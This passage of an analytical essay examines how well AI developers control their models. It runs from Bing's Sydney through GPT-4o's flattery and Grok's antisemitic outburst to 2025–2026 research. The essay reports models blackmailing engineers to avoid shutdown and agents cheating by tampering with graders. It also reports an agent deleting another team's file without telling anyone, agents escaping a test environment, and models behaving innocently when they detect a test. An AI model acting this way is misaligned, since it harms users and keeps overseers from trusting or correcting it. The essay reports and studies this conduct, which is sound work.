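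Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. It is odd that a "predecessor" was reviewing models in 2023 if the joint board's processes dated from 2021, though the companies may only have reorganised the board in between.

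Shaw's denial agrees with an earlier Microsoft statement, reported by Semafor in February 2023, that the company's Indian chat tests began in late 2020 and used earlier models. But the tests could have switched models later. Parakhin described "gradual iterations" that began with Microsoft's own Turing-Megatron model and ended with OpenAI's best, and he did not say when the change came. The replies in Gupta's post from India sound a lot like the February chatbot, which is weak evidence that the same kind of model produced both. Windows Central has since covered another report that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India, and OpenAI's lead counsel disputed that report's allegations. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand and Microsoft's comes from an interested party, so neither settles the matter.

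Both accounts reflect badly on the safety review. If Kokotajlo is right, Microsoft bypassed the board in India and the board did not pursue the matter. Shaw's account would mean that reviewers examined and approved the chatbot that went on to threaten its users.

### Whether the model's size was to blame

To support his "scary hypothesis" about larger models, Hubinger cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a December 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They had language models write large sets of test questions, then gave them to models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. Many of the questions had two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as a wish to avoid being shut down. A model that answered at random would pick that answer half the time.

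Branwen discussed the paper's charts in the comments on Hubinger's post. Among models with no RLHF, small ones stayed close to 50% on self-preservation, while those with 22 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached about 60%. Branwen speculated that the tendency toward self-preservation might be much stronger in a model as large as GPT-4. More RLHF did not reliably remove such tendencies and sometimes strengthened them.

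That gives Hubinger's hypothesis some support, but the researchers were counting answers to a questionnaire and did not measure how often a model threatens people or how much work it takes to make it stop. The finding about echoing users, which Vincent had cited, comes from the same paper and fits Bing poorly. The largest model without RLHF sided with the user's stated opinion about 75% of the time, whereas Bing was famous for arguing. One commenter who tried to reproduce this result on OpenAI's models found the tendency in none of the base models and only some of those with further training, so findings about one company's models may not carry over to another's.

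GPT-4 itself provides a better test. Before releasing it, OpenAI had experts on chemical, biological and nuclear risks try early versions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (2023). OpenAI also trained the model further with RLHF before release, and reported that the finished GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure doesn't measure hostility, but after ChatGPT users got GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't produce a stream of threats and advice about users' marriages as Bing had.

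If size alone made hostility hard to remove, the finished model should have been about as hostile as the early version. The comparison is imperfect because the two chatbots had different instructions, only Bing could search the web, and OpenAI may have kept training the underlying model. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that developers could remove, or at least hide, this kind of hostility with methods they already had.

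### A success for RLHF, or a failure to use it

On this evidence, supporters of RLHF can cite Sydney as an example of what happens without it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (the philosopher Bing had threatened with blackmail) never mention Bing in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, but their argument supports this view. They argue that RLHF made consumer chatbots possible. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but a prompt as short as "Two Muslims walked into a" could make it produce offensive stereotypes. After RLHF, people seldom saw such text unless they tried to get it. They think it silly to hold a developer responsible when a chatbot insults someone who has tricked it into doing so.

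By that standard the *Avatar* quarrel was Microsoft's responsibility, since the user had only asked for film times, and it was the kind of accident that RLHF is good at preventing. Roose's questions about a shadow self are closer to a deliberate attempt to draw out bad behavior. But Narayanan and colleagues warn that RLHF is hard to get right, and they advise against relying on it, or on any similar method, to prevent catastrophic risks without fundamental breakthroughs. A government can train its own model, and a criminal with a small budget can pay someone to strip the safety training out of an existing one. Their argument therefore supports using RLHF to keep an ordinary chatbot civil, but it gives no reason to feel reassured about much more capable systems.

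The other reading is less flattering to the companies. OpenAI had a partial remedy and, if the Journal's sources are right, told Microsoft that the model needed more work. Microsoft released it anyway, at a time when it badly wanted to take search users from Google. This suggests that a company may not use the control it has when doing so would delay a launch, and it is poor evidence that nobody could have controlled Bing Chat. Both readings are probably true, but they call for different remedies. A better training method would not have helped if Microsoft had been in too much of a hurry to use it, but a safety board willing to delay the launch might have.

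## What later models showed about control, 2025 to December 2026

Sydney is a poor test of whether careful training gives a developer control, because Bing Chat had probably missed the most important part of that training. Later models are better tests because OpenAI and Anthropic had years of practice with RLHF by 2025, so a skipped training step was no longer the obvious explanation when one of their models misbehaved.

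### ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's outburst

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

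OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and training made such answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

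Before launch, OpenAI had no test for flattery, although its published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Microsoft had reported that 71% of ratings in Bing's first week were a thumbs-up. OpenAI's experience suggests that such ratings can hide a fault and even help to cause one.

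So a developer that used the standard method carefully still got a character it did not want, partly because of the method. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong a word, since a badly weighted reward is enough to explain the flattery. Still, OpenAI knew what was wrong within three days and had an older version to go back to.

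xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an uglier failure in July. Its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. In some cases nobody had prompted the Nazi references, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI traced the trouble to a code update on the night of 7 July. It noticed the replies the next morning and paused Grok that evening.

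xAI then experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones mattered. In a statement reprinted in Willison (2025), it blamed three passages. The first instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", the second to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these had led Grok to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Bing's instructions had also called for engaging answers, and Microsoft had also complained that its model mirrored users' tone.

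This explanation suits xAI, because an instruction is easy to delete. Still, it is better evidence than anything Microsoft published about Sydney, because xAI tested it by experiment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic without new breakthroughs, thinks the cause is in the model rather than its instructions. MIRI's 2026 memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* uses Grok as its first example and does not mention Sydney. It cites Musk's complaint that changing the instructions had not worked because the problem was in the underlying model. MIRI argues that developers can only patch such faults by trial and error.

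Both explanations may be partly right. The instructions seem to have set off the outburst, but a few sentences asking for bluntness should not turn a well-trained chatbot into an admirer of Hitler. MIRI also notes that xAI eventually instructed Grok not to search for its own past opinions, or those of Musk or xAI, on contentious subjects. A similar instruction could have helped Bing, which kept finding articles about its own quarrels.

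### Why a chatbot's character changes

In 2023 people could only guess why Bing had turned from a search assistant into Sydney. Researchers have since measured similar changes inside other models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied three openly available models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. A model's internal activity as it writes is a long list of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. They then had other models play the user in long conversations and tracked this measurement from turn to turn.

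All three models drifted away from the assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. For one of them, Meta's Llama 3.3, discussing whether AIs have an inner life caused the most drift. Roose's conversation with Bing had both features, since he asked about its hidden self and encouraged it to confide in him. The study did not include Bing's model, and drift on this scale is not the same as hostility, but the results make the long-conversation explanation more plausible. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself. Quarrels that began with Bing's first reply still need another explanation.

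A related technique from Anthropic, persona vectors, starts from a description of a trait in ordinary words, such as a tendency to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. An automatic procedure produces one group of responses that show the trait and another group that do not. Averaging the model's internal activity over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives the persona vector:

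v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

A developer can measure how strongly the model's activity points along v during a conversation, which gives some warning that the trait is appearing. Without retraining the model, the developer can also strengthen the trait by adding a positive multiple of v to the activity while the model is writing, or suppress it by adding a negative multiple.

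Microsoft had nothing like this in February 2023. A measure of hostility might have caught Sydney's hostile messages to users, and a measure of romantic attachment might have caught its declarations of love, which the filter missed. But developers have to think of a trait before they can measure it, and even then they may not test for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but still had no test for it when it needed one.

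### Blackmail in a test

Bing threatened to blackmail Seth Lazar but had no means of doing so. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models could act. Anthropic placed each model in a fictional company as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, and gave it a reason to do something wrong. Models from every developer tested sometimes did so, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

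In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own Claude 4 models had done this. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chatting. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned as a base model. It treated the set-up as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

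This is close to what Vincent and Karnofsky had supposed about Bing, and they were probably right that a chatbot making threats is continuing a kind of story. The experiments show that this is only partly reassuring, because a model with access to tools can continue the story by taking actions.

Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios, but the rate of harmful behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, reduced the rate to about 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate dropped from 65%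 to 19%.

However, good results on the test could be misleading, because training directly on similar scenarios improved the score without improving behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than its successors. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz had feared this kind of false reassurance, and in this case Anthropic found it and published it.

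Sceptics fairly object that researchers built the blackmail scenario to produce blackmail, so it can't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The comparison between training methods is sounder, because each model faced the same tests.

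Other evidence suggests that developers can reduce a fault once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents' best training methods significantly reduced all ten, including on tests the agents had not used. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, whereas Sydney's behaviour had none in 2023, and the next unexpected problem may not have one either.

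*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's efforts to understand what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over well and others don't, but it suggests that seven months later Anthropic still could not count on its training to carry over well.

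### Agents that cheat

Wentworth objected in 2023 that a threatening sentence is not a threatening act, and at that time chatbots produced little except text. Companies now use AI agents to write software and run computer systems, and the most common complaint about these agents is that they cheat. They get credit for a task without properly doing it, for example by tampering with the program that grades their work.

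In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. It gave each model 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated every variant five times. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

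| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely, even among Google's own models, which range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Cheating at the higher rates is therefore avoidable with current AI, and a developer's choices must matter a great deal. Similarly, ChatGPT's more polite responses in 2023 showed that Bing's hostility was avoidable. But even the model with the lowest rate cheated sometimes. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of its real tasks, a company that gave it 10,000 tasks a day would get about 80 dishonest results daily and would have to find them.

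Faults in later models may be harder to find than Sydney's, which were easy to see. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

Some of the unwanted behaviour has also occurred outside the laboratory. Lindsey lists cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

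It is less certain that a model that cheats on small tasks will do something worse when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) makes this claim in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and there is some support for it. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That establishes a link in some models, but it doesn't show how much danger a cheating rate of 4% or 8% implies.

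### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. The promise applies even if the only evidence is indirect or based on testers' impressions, and even if user trials have gone well.

Such a rule would probably have stopped the April update, and it might have delayed Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched despite OpenAI's reported warning. Its value depends on whether a company follows it when a launch is urgent. It also can't help with faults that testers miss, and OpenAI admitted that it would find some problems only once people were using a model.

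Delaying a release does not remove every risk either. The developer's own staff may already be using the model, and an agent with access to the company's systems can do damage there. Anthropic's safety research page, *Alignment*, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude took during tests and internal use.

### How the predictions have fared

Alexander was largely right that OpenAI would fix its public-relations problem. Chatbots that threaten or insult ordinary users without provocation are now rare enough to make news, and Grok's outburst lasted about a day. When chatbots misbehave now, they are more often too agreeable than hostile. MIRI cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues that about 76,000 conversations a day carry a severe risk of distorting the user's sense of reality, though many of those users would presumably rate the chatbot favorably.

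Alexander also expected that eventually only an intelligence agency and a few obsessives would be able to break the chatbot, but that has not happened. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. At 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts can expect about three successes. That model is much harder to break than a chatbot that would explain how to hotwire a car if asked in base64, but amateurs can still break it.

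The complaints about RLHF have held up unevenly. GPT-4o is an almost perfect example of replacing one fault with another. The complaint that RLHF takes thousands of examples to make a modest difference fits the first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues, in which 10,000 examples removed only about a third of the bad behaviour. Their later attempts count against that complaint, because better examples did far more than additional ones. In 2022, the people Alexander had spoken to knew of no better technique than RLHF.

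Alexander's most important prediction was that the whole approach would fail once an AI could hide its bad behaviour or a single error could be disastrous. No disaster has tested the second part. Models now conceal things, and MIRI cites research by Schoen and colleagues in which models recognised that they were being tested and behaved innocently to pass. He had thought ChatGPT much too dumb for that. So far researchers keep catching models doing this, so the concealment is not yet very good.

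Wentworth's objection was right about Sydney. Nobody has shown that Bing was planning anything when it wrote its threats. But the objection has become less reassuring about models in general, because an agent can delete another team's file whether or not anything inside it resembles malice. The commenter who worried about connecting such models to robots better anticipated what came next, although the models were connected to computer systems instead.

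Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, has become more positive about present models but remains worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". At the start of 2024 he gave a 5 to 10% chance that simply making base models larger would cause catastrophic misalignment, and he has since lowered that to 1 to 5%. This risk is similar, though not identical, to the "scary hypothesis" he raised about Bing.

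Hubinger worries most about training models to pursue results in the world over long periods, as an AI running a business would. Such training rewards acquiring money and influence. It might produce a system with lasting goals of its own, and that system would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. Because it would score well, further training would not correct it. Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25%, and thinks developers have not yet really encountered the problem.

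An optimistic commenter on Hubinger's post argued that we can learn from AI failures as engineers learn from a bridge that falls: "If Mecha-Hitler is misaligned, we learn what not to do next time." This depends on there being a next time, which the commenter expected because AI has improved gradually and no new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Hubinger agreed that the current effort was working, but expected the problem to get substantially harder. A much more pessimistic commenter thought that Claude's well-behaved character was played by something whose real preferences were nothing like ours. Both sides expect Claude to behave well, so its good behaviour can't settle the disagreement.

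Hubinger called the failures so far the easy version of the problem because the models' bad intentions were visible, often written out in the reasoning they produce before acting. A commenter had pointed out in 2023 that a harmful plan in plain language is easy to catch. That advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team has therefore turned to inspecting the model's internal activity directly.
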